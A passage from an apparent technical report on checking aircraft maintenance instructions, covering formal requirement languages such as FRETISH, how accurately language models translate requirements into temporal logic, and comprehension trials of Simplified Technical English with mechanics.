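To check it, a program needs to know what each step changes. "Release the hydraulic pressure" makes `pressure_released` true, "loosen" makes `bolts_loose` true, and "tighten" makes it false again. The program starts from a known state, applies the steps in order and tests the rule after each one. This is what happens if a language model swaps steps 2 and 3:

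| Step | `pressure_released` | `bolts_loose` | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | Kept so far |
| 1. Stop the pump | No | No | Kept so far |
| 2. Loosen the 4 bolts | No | Yes | Broken |
| 3. Release the hydraulic pressure | Yes | Yes | Broken at step 2 |
| 4. Remove the bolts and the cover | Yes | Yes | Broken at step 2 |
| 5. Install the cover and the bolts | Yes | Yes | Broken at step 2 |
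| 6. Tighten the 4 bolts | Yes | No | Broken at step 2 |

In the correct order, the state after step 2 would be "yes, no", and the rule would be permanently satisfied. Both versions contain the same six sentences and numbers and leave the pump in the same final state, so only the intermediate state shows the danger. The check doesn't require a correct original for comparison, so it would also find the fault in an approved text with the steps in the wrong order.

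The same program can detect some of the other errors in the pump instruction. If a model writes "apply" for "release", `pressure_released` is still false at the step that loosens the bolts. If the model omits that step, step 4 fails, because nobody can remove a tight bolt. A wrong torque changes nothing in the table, so comparing the instruction with the source record remains the better way to find it.

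Whether the program catches a lost condition depends on how somebody has described the steps. If "release the hydraulic pressure" makes `pressure_released` true at once, the program will pass a procedure that no longer tells the mechanic to wait for the gauge to read zero. To catch the omission, the program needs a separate fact, `gauge_zero`, which becomes true only when the mechanic has read the gauge.

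The rule itself may also be too weak. Once the pressure has been released, the formula requires nothing more, so it would accept a procedure that releases the pressure, restarts the pump and then loosens the bolts. The stricter rule "Whenever bolts_loose Mechanic shall immediately satisfy pressure_released" gives `G (bolts_loose -> pressure_released)`, which fails if the system is under pressure at any time while a bolt is loose.

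### What logic can find

A program that has the requirements as formulas can look for four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example | Why the software finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The valve shall always be closed; the valve shall eventually be open | No sequence of moments satisfies both formulas |
| Requirements that no system could meet | Two rules that demand opposite actions in the same situation | Some situation leaves no permitted response |
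| A rule that never applies | "Whenever bolt_loose", when the procedure uses the name `bolts_loose` | The condition is never true, so the rule passes everything |
| A step whose precondition fails | Remove the cover while the bolts are tight | The state before the step lacks a fact that the step needs |

Requirements that do not contradict each other can still be impossible to meet. For example, the dressing robot had to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. It also had to use more than one input channel before confirming whenever the user's spoken command was incomplete. The robot cannot do both if a command is incomplete at a risky moment, and it cannot prevent people from speaking unclearly. FRET's realisability check, which looks for situations of this kind, found the conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a revised requirement but did not report whether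 it removed every conflict.

A safety rule that never applies is dangerous because the software still reports success. A missing letter in a name can cause this, and the rule will still look correct on the page.

### What the FRET case studies found

Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 requirements from an analysis of how the dressing robot could hurt somebody. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, and produced 117 different FRETISH requirements. The researchers split up original requirements that contained several obligations, and found that some others were equivalent. They also had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one place and 5 ticks of the system clock in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. Of the 117 requirements, 38 used "before", like the pump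 rule, and 44 used "immediately".

The realisability check reported faults at the first moment in four of the six categories of requirement. The researchers concluded that the requirements did not specify the robot's starting state in enough detail. For the pump, the equivalent would be a procedure that does not state whether the bolts are tight at the beginning. The check also ran out of time on several groups of requirements and crashed on one.

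*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes four earlier projects. In one, Collins Aerospace supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English for an aircraft engine controller, which grew to 42 in FRETISH after discussions with the company's engineers and a study of 20 test cases. In another, on a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, the researchers used the formulas to build monitors that detected violations while the system was running.

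These projects show that putting a requirement into FRETISH makes people ask what it means. None of them measured how many faults a careful reviewer would have found without the tool, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not count the points that needed clarification. All of them concern software and machines. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of maintenance instructions, where the "component" would be a mechanic.

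The main drawback is the work of converting the text into a controlled language. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, in NASA's workflow, engineers rewrite each requirement in FRETISH by hand before any software can check it. Language models could take over that step.

### How well do models translate into logic?

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that finds the Sun and one that manages propulsion. Two annotators independently wrote a formula for each requirement, and a senior engineer reviewed the final versions. The requirements averaged 43.7 tokens, about three times the length of those in academic test sets, and 63% had conditions nested inside other conditions.

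In Req2LTL, a model first breaks a requirement into a tree of conditions, time relations and simple facts. A program then checks the tree and converts it into a formula using fixed rules. For example, one requirement is that a warning light must come on at some point if the temperature rises above 50 while the system is in valid mode. Its tree has the mode at the top, the temperature below it and the light at the bottom. This approach applies the record-first method for runway closures to logic.

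The table shows the results with GPT-4o as percentages of the 112 requirements. Two experts judged whether each formula meant the same as the reference.

| Method | Correct meaning | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.8 | 89.3 |
| Best competing method | 65.2 | 94.6 |
| Req2LTL without the tree | 65.2 | 98.2 |
| Req2LTL without step-by-step construction | 58.9 | 94.6 |
| Req2LTL without the check of the tree | 84.8 | 90.2 |
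| Req2LTL, complete | 88.4 | 100.0 |

GPT-4o on its own identified 98.5% of the individual facts, so it failed mostly at combining them. In one requirement, a value had to be the average of two sensor readings "unless" the system switched to one sensor or regained its GPS signal. GPT-4o treated these exceptions as conditions for the rule to apply at all, rather than as events that end it.

Req2LTL's score excludes requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within 5 seconds, because basic temporal logic cannot express them. Maintenance and emergency instructions contain many such limits, and FRETISH does have a field for them.

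Other evidence for structured intermediate languages is weaker than Req2LTL's loss of 23 points without its tree. Mavridou and colleagues found in one of their own projects that translating into FRETISH first made the final formulas more accurate, but they give no figures. They also cite a study, *InterTrans* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024), that reports a gain of 18 to 43 percentage points from structured intermediate steps. *InterTrans* is about translating computer programs. A model translated, for example, Python into Java by way of C++, and a set of tests picked out a version that worked. We can't infer much about prose from this gain, because no such tests exist for prose.

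Newer models do better, even without any special structure. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from ordinary English into logic, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. Success on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

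The failures were uneven. Nine of the 15 requirements had success rates above 80%, but one had only 17%. It permitted a manual override except under two dangerous conditions. With `a` for the automatic mode, `e` and `h` for the two conditions and `p` for permission to override, a typical wrong answer was:

```
G ((a & !e & !h) -> X p)
```

This formula permits the override when neither danger is present but doesn't forbid it when either is, so a system that always allows the override satisfies it. The missing part is `G ((e | h) -> !p)`, where `|` means "or". A maintenance manual might allow mechanics to open a panel except when the engine is running, and a formula with the same fault would not forbid them from opening it while the engine is running.

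### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Newcomb and Ochoa recorded only two syntax errors in 450 formulas, but 32 cases of missing content and 23 of logic that would accept a violation. Software can decide with certainty whether a formula is syntactically valid because the grammar of logic is completely defined. The meaning of English has no complete definition, so there is no automatic way to compare the original statement with its formal version, as *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) points out.

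A syntax check can catch a smaller share of the errors when the tool is better. In the test by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o alone got 63 of the 112 formulas wrong, and a syntax check would have caught 12 of them. Req2LTL got 13 wrong, and a syntax check would have caught none.

A wrong formula also makes any proof based on it unreliable. Suppose a model translates the pump rule as `G (bolts_loose -> F pressure_released)`, which requires somebody to release the pressure at some point if the bolts are loose. The procedure with the swapped steps releases the pressure one step later, so the software would correctly prove that this dangerous procedure satisfies the formula.

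Even a perfect formula does not determine what its symbols mean. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) explains that renaming every symbol in a formula to something arbitrary leaves it logically identical. A logical check therefore cannot establish whether `pressure_released` means that the mechanic has opened a valve or that the gauge shows zero.

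Experts disagree about correct translations too. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports removing 48.43% of the data in existing test sets after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. The reference answer for the sensor requirement above may be another case. It uses the symbol `U`, and `p U q` requires q to happen eventually. A system that keeps both sensors forever and never regains GPS would therefore break the rule, even though the English word "unless" does not imply that the exception will ever occur.

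### Translating several times

One way to check a translation into logic is to produce several formulas for the same sentence and compare them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025) describes an Amazon service that checks statements against written policies, such as those of banks and hospitals. A language model turns the policy into logic, with optional help from a person. The service then translates each new statement several times and tests whether the formulas are equivalent. The paper reports soundness above 99%, meaning the service almost never confirms a statement that does not follow from the policy. The service could still fail to confirm many correct statements, so the figure does not measure its usefulness.

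The comparison has to use logical equivalence, because formulas with the same meaning can look different. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model but repeated the same formula least often. Many of its formulas for the same requirement were written differently but had the same meaning.

Comparing translations cannot reveal a misreading that they all share. For the manual override, four of the six models were wrong in all five attempts, often because they reversed the "if-then". Errors in the formal version of the policy also go undetected, because every statement is tested against it.

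In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model turns a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning, by a separate measure, as the rules that passed. The test is therefore informative, but the researchers acknowledge that it can miss errors. If the first formula is wrong and the model describes it accurately in English, the second formula will repeat the mistake and the two will agree. Oksanen's back-translator, by contrast, hid errors by being inaccurate. In both cases, someone still has to compare the back-translation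 with the original sentence.

### Deriving the possible readings by rule

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) describes a program that checks a language model's translation of an English sentence into a logical formula without using a language model as the judge. The program parses the sentence with a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, derives every reading the grammar allows, and turns each reading into a formula. A solver then compares these formulas with the language model's. If one of them is equivalent, the program certifies the translation. If it has searched all the readings it can handle and none matches, it rejects the translation. In uncertain cases it gives no verdict.

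The researchers altered correct formulas in one place each, for example by adding a negation or reversing an implication. FOL-Proof made no mistakes on more than 64,000 altered and unaltered formulas. The best language model judging the same formulas reached a balanced accuracy of 89.0% on one test set and 96.5% on another. On translations that models had produced, FOL-Proof agreed with the reference in at least 99.7% of cases.

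This reliability leaves many questions unanswered. When the researchers let a reasoning program answer only those questions for which FOL-Proof had certified every sentence, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in the three test sets. Those sets contain short, regular sentences about simple facts and rules, so the program would probably abstain more often on engineers' notes.

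The few wrong approvals came from sentences with more than one grammatical reading. FOL-Proof approved a formula meaning "No A is P" for sentences of the form "Some A is not P". In a checklist, it could approve a formula meaning "No valve is closed" for "Some valves are not closed". The grammar allows that reading, though hardly any speaker would intend it, so the program can show that a formula is a possible meaning of the sentence but not that it is the writer's meaning. A source sentence in Attempto would not have this problem, because Attempto permits only one reading of each sentence.

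FOL-Proof also has no symbols for time, so it cannot check "before", which the pump rule depends on. It matches names only if they come from the same word. If a model wrote "vent" where the source has "release", FOL-Proof would not certify the model's formula, although a mechanic might accept the two as the same action.

### Letting engineers read the FRETISH sentence

The remaining response is to have the model write FRETISH instead of a formula. It would write "Mechanic shall before bolts_loose satisfy pressure_released", an engineer would compare that with the original instruction, and FRET would produce the formula by rule. The engineer can read the sentence without knowing what `V` means. FRET also displays an explanation and, for requirements without probabilities, a diagram.

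A reader can notice errors that no solver would. Mavridou and colleagues list a requirement for automatic taxiing, take-off and landing that sets the probability of detecting an obstruction on the runway at "greater than 0.99%". Taken literally, that threshold is less than one chance in a hundred. The FRETISH version has 0.9999, which is surely closer to what the engineers wanted, but both numbers are valid probabilities, and only somebody who understands runways would question the first.

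Reading takes time and does not catch every error. The 21 requirements in that set took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. For the dressing robot, an expert on the robot and an expert on FRET checked every sentence, but two different requirements still became the same FRETISH sentence. The first requires the robot to listen for the user's voice while the robot is speaking, and the second requires it to stop speaking when the user starts. The FRETISH sentence expresses only the second.

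FRETISH looks familiar, which can also mislead readers. The company that supplied the taxiing requirements praised the language and said it was quick to learn, but warned that its conditions and modes go beyond "the immediate natural intuition of a novice user". A mechanic might well read "upon bolts_loose" and "whenever bolts_loose" as the same thing. With "upon", the rule tests the pressure only at the moment the bolts come loose, so a procedure that restarts the pump while the cover is off would pass.

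## Do readers make fewer mistakes with controlled text?

A newcomer to FRETISH has to learn what "upon" means, but mechanics do not have to learn STE, according to Orlando Chiarello, who then chaired the group that maintains the standard. He said in AeroSafety World's *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007) that they only have to read an English text "that is clear and easy". Whether they find it easier matters for checking, because both the reviewer who approves an instruction and the mechanic who follows it have to understand it. A reviewer who misreads a step may approve an error, and a mechanic may misread a correct step and do the wrong thing. Comparing the text with its source record cannot prevent the mechanic's mistake.

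In an example that ICAO called anecdotal, a service bulletin "proscribed" a procedure, meaning it was forbidden. The technician took the word for "prescribed" and carried out the procedure. An STE writer would have used "Do not", which is harder to mistake for its opposite.

### Comprehension tests in the 1990s

Most aircraft manufacturers had adopted Simplified English, as STE was then called, before anyone had measured whether it helped mechanics. Researchers tested this in a series of trials in the mid-1990s. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) compares five of them as background for a new cockpit language at Airbus.

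Shubert and colleagues ran the earliest of the five, in 1995. They gave readers one of two aircraft maintenance procedures, in Simplified English or in ordinary English, and tested how well the readers understood it and could find information in it. Simplified English significantly improved comprehension of the more complex procedure and made information in it easier to find. It made no significant difference on the simpler procedure. Non-native speakers seemed to gain more than native speakers, but the two groups were too unequal in size to compare statistically.

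Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996), in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*, tested how well 175 working aircraft technicians understood workcards, the instruction sheets for individual maintenance jobs. The 16 cards varied in difficulty, language and page layout, and different technicians received different versions. Technicians understood the Simplified English cards significantly better, and the gain was largest on the difficult cards and among non-native speakers. Layout had no effect.

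Two dissertations then looked only at non-native speakers, the readers for whom manufacturers had created the language. Eckert (1997), in *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension*, tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors from Mexican aviation schools on task cards developed by Boeing. Scores were higher with Simplified English, but the difference was not statistically significant. Stewart (1998), in *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures*, tested 41 electronics students from 21 countries at a technical school in British Columbia, assigning each at random to one version of a procedure. The Simplified English group did somewhat better, but again not significantly. Students with weaker English seemed to benefit more than those who read well.

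None of the five trials found that Simplified English saved a significant amount of time. In the trial by Shubert and colleagues, readers of the easier procedure took longer with the Simplified English version.

### Errors in real work

A mechanic who passes a comprehension test on a card may still do the job incorrectly. *Effects of job instruction on maintenance task performance* (Chervak and Drury, 2002) measured how well people did the job. Experienced and inexperienced participants did an easy and a difficult maintenance task on a small internal combustion engine, following instructions in the original English, in Simplified English or in a hybrid.

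Participants made fewer errors with Simplified English than with the original instructions, and more with the hybrid. Errors were less common on the easy task and among experienced participants, but the effect of the language did not depend on task difficulty or experience. In the comprehension tests, by contrast, the benefit appeared mainly on difficult cards.

This is the most relevant of the older trials because it measured errors in the work, which can injure people, but its result is less certain than it looks. Jahchan and colleagues also cover Chervak's 1996 master's thesis on how Simplified English affects the performance of a maintenance procedure, and report that it found no significant advantage. The thesis and the journal article probably describe the same experiment, in which case the conclusion depends on how one analyses the data.

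If the hybrid result holds, it is a concern for text written by language models. The untrained Mistral model at Saab produced a similar mixture, leaving unapproved words such as "perform" in its STE. Nobody has shown that such a mixture causes errors, but text that follows half of the rules may not give half of the benefit.

### The FAA's studies of language error

By the 2000s, US airlines were sending much of their maintenance to contractors abroad, and the FAA wanted to know whether mechanics there had trouble with English documents. Drury, Ma and Marin surveyed 941 maintenance staff at 19 sites in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States. They asked the staff how often particular misunderstandings occurred and tested their comprehension of task cards.

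*Language error in aviation maintenance* (Drury and Ma, 2005) reports the part of a study done in Chinese-speaking countries, with 254 participants at nine sites. Participants reported that four of the seven kinds of misunderstanding happened four or five times a year. In the test, they worked at whatever speed kept their accuracy constant, so any benefit from a better document could appear only as time saved. Only a Chinese translation helped significantly, making readers about 10% faster.

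The full study reached a similar result. According to AeroSafety World, Simplified English "had no consistent effect" on non-native speakers outside the United States, which surprised the researchers. A bilingual coach and a glossary did not help significantly either, although many maintenance companies used them. Only translation consistently reduced misunderstanding. A partial translation that left technical terms in English worked as well as a full one.

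| Trial | Readers | Task | Effect of Simplified English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shubert and colleagues, 1995 | Native and non-native speakers | Comprehension test, two procedures | Better on the complex text only |
| Chervak, Drury and Ouellette, 1996 | 175 technicians | Comprehension test, 16 workcards | Better, mainly on difficult cards and for non-native speakers |
| Eckert, 1997 | 148 people at Mexican aviation schools | Comprehension test, Boeing task cards | Higher scores, not significant |
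| Stewart, 1998 | 41 non-native students in Canada | Comprehension test, one procedure | Higher scores, not significant |
| Chervak and Drury, 2002 | Experienced and inexperienced participants | Maintenance on a small engine | Fewer errors, but more with a hybrid |
| Drury and Ma, 2005 | 254 staff in Chinese-speaking countries | Comprehension test, work documents | None significant; translation about 10% faster |
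| Drury, Ma and Marin, in AeroSafety World | 941 staff in four regions, including Asia | Comprehension test, task cards | None consistent outside the United States; translation helped |

### Why the results differ

Some of the trials were too small to settle the question. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial with two groups of n readers can reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely readers' scores vary. Stewart had about 20 readers in each group, so he could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.9, which is very large for a change of wording. Chervak, Drury and Ouellette had about 87 in each group and could detect an effect half that size, so Stewart's result does not contradict theirs. Eckert's result is harder to explain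 by sample size, because he had 148 participants.

The difficulty of the text matters too. The gains came from long, complicated cards, where a reader has more to keep in mind. If most readers can already answer the questions about an ordinary card, a simpler version can't raise their scores much. This is probably true of the pump instruction, which has five short steps.

Simplified English may also be less useful in places where people mostly speak another language, as Drury, Ma and Marin suggested. Eckert's result in Mexico fits that suggestion. Reading ability could explain the pattern, since controlled text would help only mechanics who read English well enough to understand the simplified version but not the original. The non-native technicians in the United States and the weaker readers at Stewart's Canadian school used English every day and may have been in that group. No trial tested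 this explanation directly.

Together, the trials support using Simplified English for long, difficult instructions whose readers have moderate English. They give little reason to expect a benefit for short, easy instructions. No trial found that text fully converted to Simplified English made comprehension worse, although very terse wording can be harder to understand than a complete sentence.

### Translation and its cost

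For mechanics with little English, the FAA's results favour a translation over a simpler English text. In 2007, Philip Shawcross of the International Civil Aviation English Association told AeroSafety World that translation was slow and costly, and that computer-assisted translation of technical texts was "still very far from being reliable". Language models have removed most of the delay and cost. But someone still has to check every translation, because it may contain a wrong torque or a missing "not". STE avoids this problem because everyone reads the same English version.

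A company could combine the two methods by writing the original in STE, which gives a translator or a model short sentences with fixed terms, and then translating it for mechanics who need it. Leaving the technical terms in English would make the translation easier to check, since a program could look for "pump cover" in every language version without a list of equivalents. It would also prevent mistakes like the one that turned Saab's word for an access panel into "doors" and "lids". Mechanics might do just as well with these partial translations, since they worked as well as full ones in the FAA study. But that study used translations made before language models, and nobody seems to have repeated it with machine-translated STE.

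### Which rules help?

The older trials compared whole texts, so they cannot show which of Simplified English's rules produced the gains. In *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*, Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026) separately tested ten rules for a controlled French they are developing for nuclear procedures. They took 20 sentences from real instructions and rewrote each to follow one rule. Three professionals confirmed that the new versions kept the meaning. The researchers then wrote cooking sentences with the same grammatical structures, so that knowledge of nuclear plants would not help readers.

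The participants were 55 nuclear engineers and 34 people from outside the industry, all fluent in French. Each trial had four steps:

1. The participant memorized a three-digit number, which occupied part of the memory needed for reasoning about the sentence.
2. The sentence appeared for a time that depended on its number of words.
3. The participant judged a statement about it with "yes", "no", "maybe" or "I don't know".
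4. The participant recalled the number.

| Rule | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| At most 25 words in a sentence | None found |
| Positive wording instead of a negation | Better for everyone |
| A noun instead of a pronoun | None found |
| Explicit "if" and "otherwise" | Better in the cooking sentences only |
| Condition before the main clause | None found |
| Infinitive verbs for commands | None found |
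| "Must be" for a required state | None found |
| Quantities in figures, not words | Better for everyone |
| Mathematical symbols for inequalities | None found |
| "X or more" and "X or less" | Better for everyone |

The three rules that helped everyone had sizeable effects, each accounting for 23% to 28% of the variation in accuracy that remained after allowing for the other factors. They cover numbers, limits and negations, where errors are dangerous. The result on negations supports ISO's preference for "Leave the tabs" over "Do not remove tabs". ISO's preferred wording also leaves no "not" for a model to drop.

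Two rules that STE shares, on sentence length and on putting conditions first, showed no benefit, but this is weak evidence against them. The test used 20 instructions for ten rules, so each participant saw only about two sentences per rule, and a badly chosen pair could hide an effect. Participants also read each sentence on its own, whereas a mechanic reads a whole procedure. The rule on pronouns had little chance to help, because a single sentence seldom mentions a second part that "it" could refer to. Also, 41 of the 89 participants stopped after the first five rules.

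Engineers understood nuclear instructions equally well with and without an explicit "if", apparently because they knew which reading made sense. In the cooking sentences, where they had no such knowledge, the explicit version helped them as much as it helped other readers. Martel and colleagues conclude that experts reading familiar material may not even notice an ambiguity that would confuse a novice. An expert reviewer is therefore well qualified to judge whether an instruction is right for the machine, but may be a poor judge of whether an apprentice will understand it. A reviewer who knows to wait until the gauge shows zero could also mentally supply that condition without noticing that the text omits it.

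### Understanding a wrong instruction

All of these trials used text that people had written, and they measured whether readers understood it or worked from it correctly. A reader can understand an instruction without noticing that it is wrong. If a comprehension test includes the sentence "Tighten the 4 bolts to 450 Nm" and asks for the torque, a reader who answers "450 Nm" gets full marks even if that torque is wrong.

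Clear wording could even make a wrong instruction harder to notice. In the FAA study, colleagues usually discovered a misunderstanding because the mechanic asked for help or looked puzzled, typically before anyone had made a maintenance error, so most of these language errors were harmless. But a mechanic has no reason to look puzzled by a short, grammatical command that gives the wrong value, though an awkward sentence might have prompted a question.

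None of these trials asked reviewers to find planted errors. The experiment proposed earlier for machine checkers, with the same errors planted in ordinary English and in STE, would also work with human reviewers. They would mark suspected errors, and the researchers would record their detection rate, false alarm rate and time taken. Some reviewers should have the source record beside the text and others should not, because checking text against a source is a different task from checking it alone.

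STE may help reviewers who have the record, because they must find each value in the text before they can compare it, and Shubert and colleagues found that Simplified English made information in complex procedures easier to locate. It is less likely to help reviewers without the record, who depend on what they already know about the machine, because simpler wording doesn't add to that knowledge. These predictions come from studies of comprehension, and a trial could prove them wrong.

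### Mechanics who do not follow the text

Even a correct instruction that everybody understands prevents accidents only if the mechanic follows it. Key, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Compliance in Aviation Maintenance*, an FAA handbook, report that failure to follow procedures contributes to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related events, depending on the investigation. The rate has stayed steady for two decades, during which STE was already in wide use. Only 16% to 34% of these failures are deliberate. The causes of the rest include misread instructions, fatigue, time pressure, poor supervision and missing tools or parts.

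Rewording the maintenance instruction would not have prevented a 1990 accident in which the left windscreen of a British Airways BAC-111 blew out during the climb and the captain was partly sucked out. A maintenance manager had fitted bolts that were smaller than specified. The right bolts were out of stock, and he had chosen replacements by eye, against the advice of the stores supervisor. He was working his first night shift after several days off and had slept for an hour and a half. No rule required anyone to review his work.

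In January 2003 a Beechcraft 1900D crashed on take-off, killing everyone aboard. A newly hired mechanic had adjusted the elevator controls incorrectly, and the aircraft's centre of gravity was too far back. The mechanic had never done that maintenance check before and skipped steps, one of which would probably have revealed the mistake. The inspector thought close supervision was unnecessary because the mechanic had worked on flight controls before. Investigators also found that the work cards and manuals needed to be more accurate and complete. The faulty drawing of a trim drum was involved in a separate Beechcraft 1900D accident that year.

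Documents contribute to the problem, and mechanics spend 25% to 45% of their time using them. Key and colleagues describe manuals as often confusing, incomplete, inconsistent or inaccurate. A 2011 helicopter crash near Las Vegas, which killed everyone aboard, followed maintenance done with work cards that did not clearly separate the steps for installing a part from those for inspecting it. STE's rule of one instruction per sentence addresses that kind of fault. The handbook also recommends consistent language, active verbs and concrete words.

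It also recommends trying out procedures with mechanics before releasing them, because writers often do not know the conditions in which people will use their text. A language model that rewords an engineer's notes does not add that knowledge. When researchers asked maintenance staff whether the manual describes the easiest way to do a job, only 18% agreed. A mechanic who knows an easier way may not follow the approved one, even if the manual describes it more clearly.

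## What can a controlled language no longer say?

A language model that rewords an engineer's notes adds no knowledge of the job, and it may have to leave out a reason, a doubt or an exception that the controlled language cannot express. STE loses little of this because it keeps most of English, but languages that software can interpret with certainty lose much more.

### Scoring the languages

The PENS scheme in Kuhn's survey scores a language from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity.

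| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Most complex sentences are ambiguous without their context | Every text has exactly one meaning, which software can compute |
| Expressiveness | The language lacks general statements ("every bolt") or relations between two things | A writer can state anything that one person can tell another |
| Naturalness | Texts consist largely of symbols and brackets | Whole documents read like ordinary writing |
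| Simplicity | Nobody can describe the language completely | A complete description fits on one page |

Simplicity concerns how much a programmer would need to know to build a complete interpreter, so a language with a high score may still be hard for people to learn.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| STE | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
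| FAA air traffic phrases | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Airbus Warning Language | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Attempto | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| FRETISH (estimate) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Kuhn's survey is older than FRETISH, so the last row is estimated from its definitions. FRET gives every sentence exactly one formula, which suggests a 5 for precision. English speakers can roughly follow "Mechanic shall before bolts_loose satisfy pressure_released" but would not accept it as a proper sentence, which suggests a 3 for naturalness. FRETISH gets a 1 for expressiveness because it has no word for "every" or "all".

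FRETISH's score of 1 looks harsh beside Attempto's 3. Kuhn's test for expressiveness covers general statements, relations, if-then rules and negation, but not time. FRETISH can require one thing to happen before another, which maintenance depends on, but this doesn't raise its score. The scores are therefore a rough guide to what a language can't express, and a company would still have to try the language on its own instructions.

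Across the 100 languages, the more expressive ones were much harder to describe completely (a correlation of −0.82). That helps explain why checkers for STE leave so much to human judgement.

### Reasons, likelihoods and exceptions

Suppose an engineer adds this invented note to the pump instruction:

> Keep the threads dry, because oily bolts will probably stretch too far at 45 Nm, unless you are fitting the cover only for storage.

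In STE it could become:

> Do not put oil on the threads. If there is oil on the threads, a torque of 45 Nm can cause damage to the bolts. If you install the cover only for storage, you can put oil on the threads.

In FRETISH, where "!" means "not", it could become:

```
Whenever !storage Mechanic shall immediately satisfy !oil_on_threads
```

The source record for the pump has only the entry "Threads: No oil".

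| Part of the note | STE | FRETISH | Source record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Reason | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| "Probably" | Weakened to "can" | Lost | Lost |
| Storage exception | Kept | Kept | Lost |

The word "can" covers a risk of one in ten thousand as well as nine in ten, so the mechanic no longer knows how seriously to take the danger. The probability field in FRETISH cannot express that risk, because it sets how often the response must hold. Adding "with probability > 0.9" to the rule against oiling the threads would allow the mechanic to oil them in almost one case in ten.

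A writer could state the danger in Attempto as a separate fact, such as "Every bolt that has an oily thread is damaged". But that turns a probability into a certainty, and software would then conclude that bolts oiled for storage are damaged. The writer also couldn't give the fact as the reason for the prohibition, because the first-order logic behind Attempto has no way to express "because".

The source record forbids oil and omits the exception for storage, so a later faithfulness check would flag an instruction that correctly allowed oil for storage.

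Simplifying text for human readers can also remove content. Jahchan and colleagues criticize a Plain English example that reduces a sentence about high-quality learning environments to "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly." The new version is far easier to read but excludes universities and teaching at home. A model that changed "any fuel container" to "the fuel tank" would narrow a safety rule in the same way.

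The dressing-robot project shows how a formal language can remove a choice. One hazard analysis recommended that the robot track the user and give an alert at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. Chakraborty and colleagues split this into three requirements, each with its own "shall", which removed the option of doing only some of them. In this case, requiring all three is probably safer.

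The same project shows why reasons are worth keeping. Two hazards from different stages of dressing led to one FRETISH sentence, which requires the robot to pause and remind the user to keep still when a collision is possible. The researchers kept the identifiers of both original requirements because, without them, an engineer who had removed the first hazard might delete the sentence and leave users exposed to the second.

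### Links between sentences

Splitting a long sentence can remove the words that connected its parts. *From Tradition to Innovation?* (Wang and Friginal, 2025) examines how the language of maintenance manuals has changed, using 8.2 million words from manuals for one type of narrow-body airliner. The older manuals date from 1983 to 2007 and the newer ones from 2005 to 2024.

The researchers used a program to count linguistic features in both sets and singled out eight that differed significantly, including word length, clauses joined by "and", and clauses beginning with "that". But for most of these features, the paper's tables and text are inconsistent about which generation used them more, so the paper is not good evidence that manuals have gained or lost links over time.

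The researchers then wrote ten pairs of passages, with and without one of six features. Coh-Metrix, a program that estimates how easy a text is to read, scored each version on eight scales from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a difference of 20 points or more as substantial, and three features produced a difference that large.

| Feature | Scores that rose with it | Scores that fell with it |
|---|---|---|
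| "That" after a verb, as in "check that the locks are installed" | Overlap of words between sentences (+72), overlap of verbs (+46) | Clarity about time (−22) |
| "And" between two clauses | Overlap of verbs (+54), concreteness of words (+43) | Simplicity of grammar (−68) |
| "That" after an adjective, as in "it is important that" | None | Likeness to a story (−30), explicit connections (−20) |

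Wang and Friginal conclude that simplification can both help and harm a text, because shorter sentences have simpler grammar but weaker connections. However, no mechanic read the passages, and a rise of 72 points from adding "that" twice suggests that the scores are unstable on such short texts. Even if the result is right, it supports an existing STE rule, which forbids writers to omit this "that".

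One of their pairs shows a more serious problem, which they do not discuss. The original tells mechanics to do a step if they expect a hard freeze and also expect the tires to freeze to the ground. The simplified version has two sentences, one for each condition, and each ends with the same instruction. In logic the two versions are:

```
Original:  (hard_freeze & tires_stick) -> step
Split:     (hard_freeze -> step) & (tires_stick -> step)
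```

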